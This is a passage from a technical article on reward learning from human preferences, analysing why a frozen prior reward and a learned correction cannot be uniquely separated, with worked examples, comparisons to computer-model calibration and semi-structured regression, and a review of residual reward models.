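Every positive κ gives a different correction, and all of them fit perfectly. (The exception is a prior that people's choices contradict so completely that h is constant; then g = −r0 for every κ.)

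In a hypothetical example, three responses, A, B and C, have prior rewards of 2, 1 and 0. People prefer A to B 62% of the time, B to C 88% of the time, and A to C 92% of the time. The log-odds are about 0.5, 2 and 2.5, so if h is set to 0 for C, it is 2.5 for A and 2 for B.

| κ | Total reward of A, B, C | Correction to A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5, 4, 0 | 3, 3, 0 |
| 1 | 2.5, 2, 0 | 0.5, 1, 0 |
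| 1.25 | 2, 1.6, 0 | 0, 0.6, 0 |
| 2 | 1.25, 1, 0 | −0.75, 0, 0 |

All four rows predict the same choices and rank the responses in the same order. An agent that simply maximises expected total reward would behave identically under any of them. (The size of the reward does matter if the agent also pays a penalty for leaving a reference policy.)

The corrections, however, imply different errors in the prior. With κ = 1, the prior underrated both A and B relative to C. With κ = 2, it was right about B and overrated A. With κ = 0.5, it underrated A and B by the same amount. The sign of g(A) − g(C) changes whatever constant we add to g, so the change doesn't depend on choosing C as the zero point.

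In general, if the true sensitivity is κ and the developer assumes κ′, the fitted correction is

g′ = c·g + (c − 1)·r0, where c = κ/κ′

If the assumed value κ′ is higher than the true κ, the fitted correction is a shrunken version of the true correction minus part of the prior, and if κ′ is too low, it is an inflated version plus part of the prior. As κ′ grows without limit, the fitted correction approaches −r0, so people appear to have rejected the prior outright.

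Preferences do settle some facts about g. The prior contributes 2 − 2 + 0 = 0 to the combination g(A) − 2g(B) + g(C), so the combination equals −1.5/κ, which is negative for every κ. People therefore place B closer to A, relative to its distance from C, than the prior does. Limits on g can also exclude some values of κ. If each correction had to lie between −1 and 1, as in the network of Cao and colleagues, any two corrections would differ by less than 2, which would rule out every κ of 2/3 or less but no larger value.

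### Why knowing the prior doesn't reveal κ

Knowing the prior is not enough to determine κ, even though κ is the only unknown in the term the prior contributes to the log-odds, κ[r0(A) − r0(B)]. A theorem by Khorasani and colleagues explains why.

In their model, each comparison has a known margin in units of reward. Its score is the unknown reward difference minus the margin, divided by an unknown scale that corresponds to 1/κ. The scale is identifiable from the scores exactly when the margins cannot be written as differences between fixed numbers, one for each response. If they can, changes in the unknown rewards can offset any change in the scale.

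A frozen prior always fails this test, because its margins are differences between values of r0. In the example, the prior's margins are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If the known margins had been 1, 1 and 3, no correction to the individual responses could have reproduced them, and the mismatch would have revealed κ. Margins like these require knowledge about a particular comparison, such as a bonus of known value for choosing A when the alternative is C but not when it is B.

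Modelers usually set an unidentifiable scale to 1, as Bierlaire notes in *Derivation of the logit model*, a teaching note on a standard model of choice. Without a prior, this is harmless because it only chooses the units for a reward that had none.

A frozen prior already has units, so setting κ = 1 becomes a factual claim. Suppose r0 is minus the robot's final distance from its target. If the engineer measures distance in metres, κ = 1 implies that, going by the prior alone, people would 73% of the time prefer a robot that stops one metre closer. In centimetres, it implies the same about one centimetre. People's preferences don't depend on the unit, so the correction has to make up the difference, and in at least one of the two cases it will contain a large multiple of the prior.

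Knox and colleagues usually ignore the temperature, but they note that a separate temperature would be useful if the training loss had other terms that depended on the size of the reward. A penalty on g is such a term.

### Same values, different corrections

The choice sensitivity also varies between people. Suppose two groups of annotators share the same total reward of 2.5 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. Careful annotators have κ = 1. Hurried annotators have κ = 0.5, so they choose A over B 56% of the time, B over C 73% and A over C 78%. A developer who assumes κ = 1 for everyone gets a correction to A of +0.5 from the careful group and −0.75 from the hurried group. The developer might well report that the groups disagree about A, when they differ only in how carefully they choose.

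Differences like this seem to exist. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) estimates a reward model and annotators' sensitivities together, using PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on chatbots. Annotators who were somewhat familiar with language models had significantly higher sensitivity than the baseline group, and those who were unsure whether they had used one directly tended to have lower sensitivity. These comparisons are meaningful if the groups share a reward, because the data then determine the ratio of their sensitivities. The data still don't determine a common factor in everyone's κ.

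Finding that factor requires outside information. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) concludes that estimating κ requires a calibration reward, a known reward that people follow when they choose. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, gave people a known reward function, asked them to choose according to it, and found the κ that best explained their choices. In their study of seven people, a fitted κ improved learning from demonstrations, which the interface made difficult to give, and did not harm learning from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

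The prior r0 is a known reward, but it can't serve as the calibration reward in ordinary preference data, because the people giving those preferences choose according to their own views. Even a proper calibration phase requires assuming that people are as consistent when following their own preferences as when following a formula they were given. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to get people to internalize a calibration reward, and they leave methods that avoid this to future work.

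They also recommend underestimating κ when no good estimate is available, because too high a value makes the learner trust people's mistakes too much. This is sensible for learning the total reward, but it doesn't protect someone interpreting the correction g, because too low a value adds extra copies of the prior to it.

Another option is to ask for absolute judgements alongside comparisons. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that two thresholds are enough to fix the constant and the scale in a related model, where every response has its own level of noise. With a frozen prior, though, the thresholds would have to be in the prior's units. Assigning the values 0 and 1 to "acceptable" and "excellent" defines a new scale whose relation to r0 is unknown.

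### When κ is more than one number

A single unknown κ is a mild assumption. The problem gets worse if κ can differ between prompts, because each prompt then has its own family of corrections. Khorasani and colleagues note that a prompt's scale can't be identified from only one pair of distinct responses, even when the margin is known, and almost all prompts in their two datasets have only one such pair. They therefore fit one network to predict the scale for all prompts, and they don't claim that it recovers the true noise in people's choices.

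If κ can differ between pairs, the preference probabilities lose nearly all their information about distance. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people who pay more attention to some comparisons than to others. Any reward that puts each compared pair in the right order can fit their data, given suitable levels of attention. In the example, the prior alone fits perfectly if κ is 0.5 for A against B, 2 for B against C, and 1.25 for A against C. The correction is then zero, although with a single κ it could not be zero for both A and B. More labels, a larger network or a Bayesian prior would not resolve this without some restriction on attention.

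Sensitivity can be negative for annotators who systematically pick the worse option. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives each expert a signed trust parameter and finds that reversing the reward and all the signs doesn't change the fit. Freezing a prior doesn't prevent this. With κ = −1, corrections of −4.5, −3 and 0 reproduce the choices between A, B and C exactly but reverse the ranking.

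At the extreme, one could learn the entire rule that connects rewards to behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes earlier work by Armstrong and Mindermann on learning that rule and the reward together from one stream of data. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a learner that favours jointly simple explanations will always have degenerate solutions available.

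### How the reward problem maps onto calibration

Multiplying out the brackets gives h = κr0 + κg, which has the same form as Kennedy and O'Hagan's original equation, ζ = ρf + δ.

| Calibrating a simulator | Correcting a prior reward |
|---|---|
| Input x | Response or trajectory |
| Real process ζ(x) | h, the score in log-odds units |
| Simulator f(x, θ) | Prior reward r0 |
| Calibration parameter θ | Adjustable weights in the prior, if any |
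| Scale factor ρ | Choice sensitivity κ |
| Discrepancy δ(x) | κg, the correction in log-odds units |
| Measurement error | Randomness in people's choices |

A frozen prior is thus like a simulator that has no θ but does have an unknown ρ. Wong, Storlie and Lee (2015), in *A Frequentist Approach to Computer Model Calibration*, conclude that one can't construct meaningful error bars for θ or δ, because many pairs of them produce the same data and so neither has a unique definition. Error bars on g have the same problem when κ is unknown. For example, Cao and colleagues train three correction networks and combine them. If all three closely agreed, that would show that the fit was stable with κ set to 1, but not whether κ is 1.

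Making the prior's weights adjustable reintroduces θ. A correction flexible enough to reproduce the prior's features can offset a change in any of these weights, as it did for the weight on speed in the three-trip example. An unknown κ adds one more free parameter. If a language model can also rewrite the formula, the possible values of θ include every program the model might write.

A prior can also change without anyone adjusting its weights. Cao and colleagues rescale the prior during training to keep it on a similar scale to the correction. Their main text describes subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation, but the formula in their appendix only divides, and only when the standard deviation is above 1. They report that this safeguard made no difference in their experiments because their priors were already small enough.

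The scaling would matter for a larger prior. If the running standard deviation rose from 2 to 4, the prior in use would go from r0/2 to r0/4, and the correction would have to gain r0/4 to keep the total the same, even though people's preferences hadn't changed. The system also stores the prior's value for each step when the robot takes it and reuses that value when updating the rewards, so steps from different stages of training could contain differently scaled versions of the prior. Interpreting the correction later would require a record of the scaling.

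Wong and colleagues warn against fitting the discrepancy together with an emulator, a fast approximation of a slow simulator. The real measurements could then bias the emulator toward reality, so that it no longer copied the simulator faithfully. They instead fit the emulator to simulator runs alone and then leave it fixed.

The same thing happens when preference labels train both the prior and the correction. The prior absorbs part of what people contributed, and the correction contains only the rest. The designer can avoid this by keeping a copy of the original prior and subtracting that copy from the final total. This restores the easy case at the start of the section, though the designer still needs a value for κ.

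### Where the analogy breaks down

The most important difference is units. A weld simulator and a ruler both give millimetres, so setting ρ to 1 is a natural default. A hand-written reward and the log-odds of human choices have no such shared unit. So ρ, which most later papers on calibration could safely drop, is the parameter that causes the trouble here.

Repeated measurement also helps less with preferences than with instruments. An engineer can learn how noisy an instrument is, separately from the quantity it measures, by repeating a measurement at the same input. Asking people about the same pair repeatedly reveals only the probability of each answer. That probability depends on the reward difference multiplied by κ, so repetition can't separate the distance between the two options from the noise in the choice. Removing all noise would be ideal for calibrating an instrument, but it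 would make people's choices perfectly consistent, and those choices would then reveal nothing about the distances.

Choices also reveal only differences in reward. In the friction example, the engineer knew that zero effort produces zero work, which is information about the discrepancy at that point. Setting the correction to C at zero only chooses a starting point for the scale and provides no information about C. Using similar knowledge with preferences would require knowing a difference, for instance that the prior has the gap between B and C exactly right. In that case, 2/κ would equal 1, so κ would be 2 and the correction to A would be −0.75.

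The reward problem is easier in one respect. A simulator may have dozens of unknown settings, and learning one doesn't determine the others. With a frozen prior, good coverage and a single κ for everyone, κ is the only unknown in the reward problem apart from the constants and shaping that were already undetermined. Even a rough estimate of κ can be useful. If a calibration study put κ between 1 and 1.2, the correction to A would lie between 0.08 and 0.5, so the developer would know it was positive.

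## Which extra assumptions make the split unique?

When a flexible correction can offset any change in the prior's weight, more preferences of the same kind won't determine how to divide the total reward between the prior and the correction, so an extra assumption is needed. For simulators, statisticians have mostly either defined the parameter as the value that fits best or used outside knowledge about the discrepancy. These approaches can give very different answers.

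### Defining the parameter as the best fit

The simplest remedy is to ask an easier question. Tuo and Wu (2015), in *Efficient Calibration for Imperfect Computer Models*, give up on the true value of θ and look for the setting at which the simulator, by itself, comes closest to reality:

θ* = the θ that minimises ∫ (ζ(x) − f(x, θ))² dx

The L2 projection defines θ* as the setting that best fits the real process ζ. If one setting fits better than all the others, θ* is unique, and unlimited measurements determine it because they determine ζ. Subtracting the model's output at θ* from ζ then gives the discrepancy. The definition doesn't involve a kernel, so changing the kernel doesn't change θ*, although it does change the value that Kennedy and O'Hagan's method targets.

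Their estimator, L2 calibration, fits a smooth curve to the measurements without using the simulator, then picks the θ that brings the simulator's output closest to that curve.

Tuo and Wu tested it on an artificial problem. The real process is e^(x/10) · sin x, for x between 0 and 2π, and the simulator gets this wrong by

√(θ² − θ + 1) · (sin θx + cos θx)

The square root is never zero, so no setting makes the simulator exact. The best setting is θ* = −0.179. Using one set of 31 noisy measurements, Sung and Tuo estimated it as −0.082 with the Kennedy-O'Hagan method and −0.184 with L2 calibration.

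Tuo and Wu also ran 1,000 simulations at each of two noise levels, using a maximum-likelihood version of the Kennedy-O'Hagan method, so their evidence is not limited to a single dataset. The table gives the average estimates, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Method | Noise variance 0.1 | Noise variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| L2 calibration | −0.179 (0.003) | −0.177 (0.071) |
| Ordinary least squares | −0.177 (0.003) | −0.168 (0.106) |
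| Kennedy-O'Hagan | −0.122 (0.007) | 0.003 (0.324) |

Ordinary least squares picks the θ that minimizes the sum of squared differences between the simulator's outputs and the measurements. If the measurements cover the inputs evenly, it estimates the same θ as L2 calibration, but less precisely, because it treats the simulator's errors as extra noise.

The Kennedy-O'Hagan method isn't always worse. In another test, where one setting made the simulator exactly right, all three methods came close to that setting. At the higher noise level, the Kennedy-O'Hagan method had about half the mean squared error of L2 calibration.

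Tuo and Wu acknowledge that their "true" value depends on how one measures error. An engineer who minimized the largest error instead of the average squared error could get a different θ*.

### Stopping the discrepancy from imitating the simulator

L2 calibration produces a single estimate, and it has no simple Bayesian version that would give a posterior for θ. Sung and Tuo describe Plumlee's 2017 workaround, which builds the best-fit idea into the Gaussian process.

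If θ* is the best fit, and isn't at the edge of the allowed range, then nudging it slightly in either direction can't reduce the squared error. The derivative of the error with respect to θ must therefore be zero, which gives

∫ (∂f/∂θ)(x, θ*) · δ(x) dx = 0

Here ∂f/∂θ describes how the simulator's output changes when θ changes slightly. The condition requires δ to be orthogonal to ∂f/∂θ, meaning that their product integrates to zero, so δ can't reproduce the effect of a small change in θ. With several parameters, there is one such condition for each.

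Plumlee restricts the prior for δ to functions that satisfy the condition. The restricted prior is still a Gaussian process, called an orthogonal Gaussian process, but it has a different covariance. The rest of the Kennedy-O'Hagan procedure works as before. Plumlee's general version also lets the modeler give some inputs more weight than others and count errors in the slope of the output as well as in its level.

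O'Hagan's machine with friction shows what this assumption can do. The simulator is βx, so its output changes in proportion to x when β changes, and the condition becomes

∫ x · δ(x) dx = 0

For effort between 0.1 and 4, a slope of 0.565 makes the integral zero, because δ is positive at low effort and negative at high effort and the two parts cancel. At the true slope of 0.65, δ is negative everywhere, so the integral can't be zero, and the condition therefore gives a unique but incorrect β.

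*Adjustments to Computer Models via Projected Kernel Calibration* (Tuo, 2017) takes a similar approach, starting with an ordinary kernel and removing the part that could imitate a change in θ. For a fast simulator with a known kernel, this is the only difference from the Kennedy-O'Hagan model, so most existing code still works. Tuo proves that the method has a solution that converges to θ* and is as precise as L2 calibration in large samples.

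However, the derivative is also zero at the worst fit. Wang (2021), in *Penalized Projected Kernel Calibration for Computer Models*, proves that with large samples any local best or worst fit becomes a local minimum of the quantity that Tuo's method minimises. These minima also approach the same value as the data grow, which makes it hard to tell the best setting from the worst. Wang therefore adds a penalty on the L2 size of δ.

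Scaled Gaussian processes, which Gu and Wang introduced in 2018, use the same kind of penalty without the orthogonality condition. According to Wang, they converge to the best fit more slowly than the other methods that target it. With one input and a fairly smooth kernel (m = 2 in Wang's formula), they would need about 5.7 times as much data to halve the error, while the other methods would need four times as much.

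A single weight on a frozen prior reward avoids the problem with worst fits, because the squared error is then a parabola in the weight and its slope is zero only at the minimum. The problem could return if the prior had a parameter that entered nonlinearly, such as the distance at which a driving reward starts to penalise the car for being too close to another. If a language model rewrites the whole formula, a small change in θ may not be defined, though one can still ask which formula fits best.

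Another remedy is to measure more than one output. Sung and Tuo cite several papers in which this made parameters much easier to identify. Suppose a welding simulator predicted both the width of the weld and its temperature. An incorrect resistance could then go undetected only if each output had a discrepancy that offset the resulting error. Such a pair of discrepancies always exists, so this remedy also relies on an assumption, that the pair is unlikely.

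### Neural networks that absorb the formula

Some statistical models add a neural network to an ordinary regression, which is closer to the way reward models work:

prediction = Xβ + network

X is a table of features, with one row per observation, and β contains the coefficients people want to interpret. The network can use the same features as well as other data, such as images. In *Semi-Structured Deep Distributional Regression*, Rügamer, Kolb and Klein (2021) call these models semi-structured. They point out that the network can learn a linear function of the features too, which makes β ambiguous in the same way as the weight on speed.

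Their solution is to apply a projection at each training step. The model takes the outputs of the network's last hidden layer and removes whatever a linear regression on X could predict, so only the remainder of those outputs contributes to the prediction. They prove that this makes the linear part identifiable.

Rügamer (2023) later found in *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks* that this method has serious drawbacks. Networks usually train on small batches, and the projection uses only the current batch. If a batch has fewer observations than X has columns, the regression can reproduce the network's output perfectly, so the projection removes all of it. The prediction for one case also depends on which other cases are in the batch. The method also makes training slower.

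Rügamer's alternative, post-hoc orthogonalisation, leaves training alone and adjusts the finished model:

1. Train the regression and the network together, without constraints.
2. Regress the network's output on X, and remove the part that this regression predicts.
3. Add the coefficients from this regression to β.

Calling the network's output u and the new coefficients b, the adjustment is

Xβ + u = X(β + b) + (u − Xb)

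Everything that leaves the network enters the linear part, so no prediction changes.

In Rügamer's simulations, the unadjusted model's coefficients were usually wrong by more than 1.5, the average size of the true coefficients. Both kinds of orthogonalisation generally recovered the true coefficients well, but their prediction errors sometimes differed widely. On the Airfoil benchmark, projecting during training gave a mean squared error of at least 113, compared with 14 or less for the post-hoc method. On some other benchmarks, the two methods hardly differed.

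Rügamer also applied the method to a dataset of about 120 million US flights. It barely changed most of the estimated effects on delays. The exceptions were the effects of scheduled departure and arrival times, which the network had partly captured.

Rügamer shows that if training penalised the coefficients, an ordinary regression in step 2 would remove too much from the network, and recommends using the same penalty in that regression. This would matter for a reward model whose training kept the prior's weights close to the engineer's original values.

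### From measurements to yes-or-no outcomes

The closest of these models to preference learning is the credit-scoring model in *FINDR* (Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook, 2026), which predicts whether a borrower will default. It adds a linear formula and a neural network to get the log-odds of default, and projects the network during training so that it contains no linear effects of the formula's features. Bradley-Terry also adds its two parts, κr0 and κg, on the log-odds scale.

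When the two parts are orthogonal, their variances add up to the variance of the log-odds, so one can calculate the share that comes from the formula. Across eight public datasets, this share ranged from 40% to 98% when the model had no fairness penalty.

Medina-Olivares and colleagues stress that identifiability is necessary for interpreting the coefficients but doesn't guarantee that they describe the model well. On a dataset of Taiwanese borrowers, the formula accounted for 53% of the variation, and using it alone would have changed 8% of the decisions. According to one feature's coefficient, a change in that feature should have raised the risk, but it lowered the full model's score for 47% of borrowers. On another dataset, the formula accounted for only 40% of the variation, but using it alone would have changed only 3% of the decisions.

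A lender sees whether each borrower defaults, so the log-odds in loan data have a meaningful zero, but preference data don't provide one.

### Projecting the example with A, B and C

In the earlier example, responses A, B and C had prior rewards of 2, 1 and 0. People's choices gave them log-odds scores of 2.5, 2 and 0, with C arbitrarily set to zero. The projection finds the multiple of the prior that is closest to these scores, and the remainder is the correction.

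Both sets of numbers must first be centred by subtracting each set's average. Otherwise the answer depends on where zero is set, which is arbitrary. Without centring, least squares would give the prior a weight of 1.4 if C's score is set to zero, and −0.1 if A's is.

With equal weights on the three responses, the centred prior is (1, 0, −1) and the centred scores are (1, 0.5, −1.5). The weight on the prior is therefore

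(1 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−1.5)) / (1² + 0² + (−1)²) = 2.5 / 2 = 1.25

Subtracting 1.25 times the centred prior from the centred scores leaves a correction of (−0.25, 0.5, −0.25) in log-odds. The prior explains 89% of the variation in the scores.

A developer could reach the same answer by applying Rügamer's steps to a finished reward model. With κ set to 1, the fitted corrections were 0.5, 1 and 0, or 0, 0.5 and −0.5 after centring. Regressing these on the centred prior gives a coefficient of 0.25, and adding this to the prior's weight raises it from 1 to 1.25. A second developer who assumed κ = 2 would start with a weight of 2 and log-odds corrections of −1.5, 0 and 0. The regression coefficient would be −0.75, again giving a weight of 1.25. The two developers would therefore agree after the projection, although their original corrections differed.

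The projection also resolves the false disagreement between careful and hurried annotators. The careful group gets a weight of 1.25 and the hurried group 0.625, and the hurried group's correction is half as large. Dividing each correction by its group's weight gives (−0.2, 0.4, −0.2) for both, which shows that the groups share the same values.

This works because the projection in effect chooses κ, picking the row with κ = 1.25 in the earlier table of possible corrections. The data contain no evidence that people's actual sensitivity is 1.25. If it is 1, the centred correction in the prior's own units is (0, 0.5, −0.5), and the prior's reward for A, relative to the average, was correct.

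### The split depends on what people compared

The responses don't have to be weighted equally. If A accounts for 60% of the appearances in the data, and B and C for 20% each, a developer might use these shares as weights, both when centring and when projecting. One could also fit the prior alone to the choices by maximum likelihood, the usual way to train a Bradley-Terry model, and subtract the result.

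| Method | Weight on the prior | Correction to A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, equal weights | 1.25 | −0.25, 0.5, −0.25 |
| Least squares, weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.156 | −0.094, 0.563, −0.281 |
| Maximum likelihood, all pairs equally common | 1.17 | −0.17, 0.5, −0.33 |

The weight moves because the prior alone would need a different weight to fit the choices in each pair: 0.5 for A and B, 2 for B and C, and 1.25 for A and C. If a developer applies least squares directly to the pairs, the result is an average of these three numbers, in which each pair counts in proportion to its frequency times the square of its gap in prior reward.

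If 80% of the comparisons are between A and B, and the other two pairs share the rest equally, the weight is 0.85. If 80% are between B and C instead, the weight is 1.65, even though people's values and choice probabilities are the same. The slope of O'Hagan's machine depended on the range of effort in the same way.

One combination of the corrections is the same under all of these choices. The correction to A, minus twice the correction to B, plus the correction to C, is −1.5 in every row of the table, apart from rounding. Three scores contain only two independent differences, and fitting a weight on the prior uses up one of them. If the prior had a second adjustable feature that wasn't a rescaling of the first, fitting its weight would use up the other, and the correction would be zero whatever people chose. Rügamer's method has the same limit when X has as many independent columns as there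 are observations.

Real datasets are larger, so the correction can vary in more ways. But each prompt has its own undetermined constant, so a developer needs to centre the scores separately for each prompt. For trajectories, it makes sense to project the returns of full trajectories instead of the rewards for single steps. Shaping that doesn't affect preferences adds the same constant to every full return, so centring removes it.

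### Best fit or true value?

Kuppa, Panesi and colleagues list the main remedies in *Model Error Embedding with Orthogonal Gaussian Processes* (2026). One is to shape the prior for δ with physical knowledge, but they favour orthogonality, partly because it gives the simulator "meaningful stand-alone" predictions. These are useful far from the data, where predictions have to rely on the simulator alone. In the friction example, the best-fitting slope extrapolated better than the true one, though both overshot badly.

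Even so, O'Hagan would not accept 0.565 as an estimate of a physical property whose true value is 0.65. The engineer's knowledge about friction at low effort can lead to the true value only if it is correct, and the measurements may not show when it is wrong.

Myhill, Martinez and Russcher (2026) combine the two approaches in *Shrinkage-Constrained Functional Calibration for Complex Computer Models*. They start from an expert's best estimate of each parameter, use a prior that discourages departures from it, and make the discrepancy orthogonal to the effects of the parameters. But they say their method "does not escape fundamental identifiability limits", and they recommend varying the priors to find out whether a correction comes from the data or from the assumptions.

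The three trips show how much this dispute can matter for rewards. The speeds were 1, 2 and 3, and the total rewards were 1, 2 and 0 because the third trip ended in a crash. After centring, the speeds are (−1, 0, 1) and the totals are (0, 1, −1), so the best-fitting weight on speed is −0.5. Under the projection, people appear to dislike speed, whereas the engineer's explanation is that they like speed and hate crashes. The correction is (−0.5, 1, −0.5), which doesn't look much like a penalty for crashing.

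An engineer who knew that the formula was right about trips without a crash could determine the split. The corrections to A and B would have to be equal, which forces w = 1 and gives the crash a penalty of 3. But suppose the engineer instead believed that the formula left out a penalty of 1 per unit of speed, because passengers also found speed uncomfortable. The correction to B would then be 1 lower than the correction to A, which forces w = 2, and people's choices would fit this belief as well as the first one.

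Whether the best fit is good enough depends partly on whether the weight has a true value. O'Hagan distinguishes tuning parameters from physical parameters. Many weights in hand-written rewards are tuning parameters, chosen to make the agent behave well, so the best fit seems a reasonable definition of them. The choice sensitivity κ is more like a physical parameter, because it describes how consistently people choose. Expressing the correction in the prior's units requires the true value of κ, which the projection doesn't provide.

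Projection has a clear advantage for an auditor. If people care about everything in the engineer's formula exactly twice as much as the engineer assumed, and κ is known to be 1, plain subtraction leaves a misleading copy of the formula in the correction. Projection gives the prior a weight of 2 and leaves the correction at zero.

But the factor of 2 came from the preferences, and it no longer appears in the correction. In general, projection attributes to the prior any preference evidence that only rescales it. If people wanted the exact opposite of the formula, the prior would get a weight of −1, the correction would still be zero, and the prior would explain 100% of the variation. So the auditor has to check the weight as well as the correction.

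Projection also credits the prior with anything correlated with it. If people care only about punctuality, and fast trips tend to be punctual, a prior based on speed will get part of the credit. Comparing fast trips that arrived late with slow trips that arrived on time would reduce the correlation, but the split would still depend on how often each kind of trip appeared.

Outside knowledge could assign the credit more accurately, but reward designers rarely have knowledge as reliable as the physics of friction. They may at least know which events their formula ignores, or believe that it is wrong about only a few events. Reward-repair methods encode such beliefs by penalising the correction during training.

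## What do reward-repair methods learn when they train a correction?

Two recent methods repair a flawed reward by freezing it and training a correction on preferences. Cao and colleagues use their Residual Reward Model to train robots with fewer comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed Preference-Based Reward Repair for priors that lead to harmful behaviour. Agents trained on the total reward do well with both methods. But many corrections would fit the same preferences, so something else must determine which one is learned.

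### Residual Reward Models

A Residual Reward Model uses the standard training loss for preferences, cross-entropy. The loss is low when the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the total reward, gives a high probability to the choices people made. Training changes only the correction:

r(s, a) = r0(s, a) + g(s, a, r0(s, a))

The network's last layer keeps g between −1 and 1, and the rescaling described earlier is meant to keep the prior at a similar size.

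The network also receives the prior's own value as an input, so it can very easily add or remove copies of the prior: it only has to learn a multiple of that one number. Orthogonalisation makes this harder.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated tasks, with ten random seeds. In four, a robot arm presses a button, sweeps a puck into a hole, opens a door or unlocks one. Two more repeat the button and puck tasks with camera images, and in the last two, a two-legged and a four-legged body must walk. A script generated the preferences by always choosing the clip with the higher true reward. The main baseline was PEBBLE, which learns the whole reward from preferences.

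On the unlocking task, agents trained on a prior alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, while agents trained on the total reward reached 100%. On the two image tasks, agents trained on the prior alone almost never succeeded, because the prior had no access to the object's current position.

The method also worked well when some labels were wrong. With 10% of labels flipped on the button task, it succeeded 98.8% of the time, against 16.0% for PEBBLE. An earlier version of the paper reported only a slight improvement on this task with the same share of wrong labels, so the size of the gap may depend on details of the set-up.

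The researchers also trained policies in simulation and ran them on a real arm. In the earlier version's hardest real-world task, picking up a cube and moving it to a goal, the method succeeded 95% of the time, while PEBBLE never did.

These results show that the prior and the correction work well together. They don't show that the correction contains only what the prior lacked.

### Why a correct prior still gets a correction

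The script in the main experiments never made mistakes, which affects what the correction learns. Suppose the prior gives clip A a return one point higher than clip B's, and the script always picks A. The prior ranks the clips correctly, but Bradley-Terry with κ = 1 gives that choice a probability of only 73%. If the correction adds a point to A's return and subtracts one from B's, the difference grows to three points and the probability rises to 95%. This reduces the loss, and a larger correction would reduce it further.

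So training can exaggerate a prior that already ranks everything correctly. How much depends on the cap, the other pairs the network has to fit, and when training stops. This is an extreme case of assuming too low a value of κ, which adds copies of the prior to the correction.

The correction g also couldn't have equalled the true reward minus the prior. True rewards in the arm tasks go up to 10 per step, but the distance-based priors are never positive and g adds at most 1, so the total was at best a scaled-down version of the true reward. A scaled-down reward is fine for training a robot, but g didn't directly measure the prior's errors.

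Human labels would bring in other considerations. In a separate study, five volunteers compared clips of a robot opening a window and saw each clip's true return to help with close calls. Cao and colleagues show one type of comparison where most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower return, because a high-scoring movement can still look clumsy.

### Turning the prior upside down

Cao and colleagues also reversed the sign of their usual distance-based prior, so that the robot earned more reward by keeping its gripper away from the object and the object away from the goal. An agent trained on this prior alone couldn't learn to unlock the door. With a trained correction, the agent reached 100% success.

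They found that for roughly the first 30,000 steps, most of the total reward came from the reversed prior. Within 50,000 steps, the total agreed with almost all of the true preferences, and the correction soon outweighed the prior. Their explanation is that a reversed prior is still informative. Clips with a higher prior reward tend to lose, so the network can learn to subtract the prior.

If two runs end with the same total reward, T, but one starts from the sensible prior, p, and the other from −p, their corrections are T − p and T + p, which differ by 2p. Agents trained on T would have the same incentives in both cases, although the second correction contains two more copies of the distance formula than the first. If T equaled p, the first correction would be zero and the second would be 2p.

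Success at the task is therefore no evidence that the method has separated the prior from what the preferences added. Learning speed is somewhat better evidence of the prior's quality, though it doesn't show what the correction contains. With the reversed prior, the method learned the unlocking task more slowly than PEBBLE did.

### How much of a prior can the correction reverse?

The limit on g restricts this kind of reversal. Cao and colleagues don't calculate by how much, but we can infer it. Turning r0 into −r0 requires g = −2r0, which stays between −1 and 1 only if r0 lies between −0.5 and 0.5. For a normally distributed prior with mean 0 and variance 1, about 38% of steps fall in that range. Outside that range, the allowed correction closest to −2r0 gives the following totals.

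| Prior reward | Reversed value wanted | Correction needed | Correction allowed | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | −4 | −1 | 1 |

The bottom row should have the lowest total reward, but it has the highest.

A correction g that is only slightly larger in magnitude than r0, with the opposite sign, covers more of the range. It reverses the order of steps with prior rewards between −1 and 1, about 68% of the total. No correction can reverse the order of two steps whose prior rewards are more than 2 apart, because the corrections to any two steps differ by at most 2. Under the same normal distribution, about 16% of randomly chosen pairs are that far apart. For clips of equal length, the same limit applies to the average prior reward per step.

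The distance-based priors in the experiments were probably much easier to reverse, because their magnitudes were about 0.01 to 1. If a prior's values span less than 1, the correction can reverse it exactly, apart from a constant. The 100% success therefore doesn't show that the method could reverse a prior with unit variance.

### Two reasonable priors, two different corrections

The same ambiguity arises with sensible priors. For the two-legged walker, Cao and colleagues used one prior that only penalises leaning and another that the language model GPT-5 wrote after reading the task's source code.

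The true reward multiplies a posture score by a speed score, so standing still earns a sixth of the maximum. GPT-5's formula adds posture to speed instead, which gives a motionless walker half the maximum. The formula also penalises walking faster than 1 metre per second, which the true reward doesn't.

The table compares the corrections that would make the total match the true reward, for a perfectly upright walker at full height. It assumes that GPT-5's scores are shifted down by 1, so they run from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 2. Both corrections are relative to standing still.

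| Behaviour | True reward | Leaning prior | Correction | GPT-5 prior | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walking at 1 m/s | 1 | 0 | +0.83 | 1 | −0.17 |
| Walking at 1.5 m/s | 1 | 0 | +0.83 | 0.14 | +0.70 |

Someone reading only the first correction would conclude that people like walking. The second suggests that people slightly dislike walking at 1 metre per second and like going faster. Both are accurate, because each measures the difference from its own prior.

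GPT-5's prior was the strongest type of prior on the arm tasks, but on the walking tasks it led to slower learning than the leaning prior. Cao and colleagues explain that on the walker the correction first had to cancel part of the reward for standing still.

### Should the winner go up or the loser go down?

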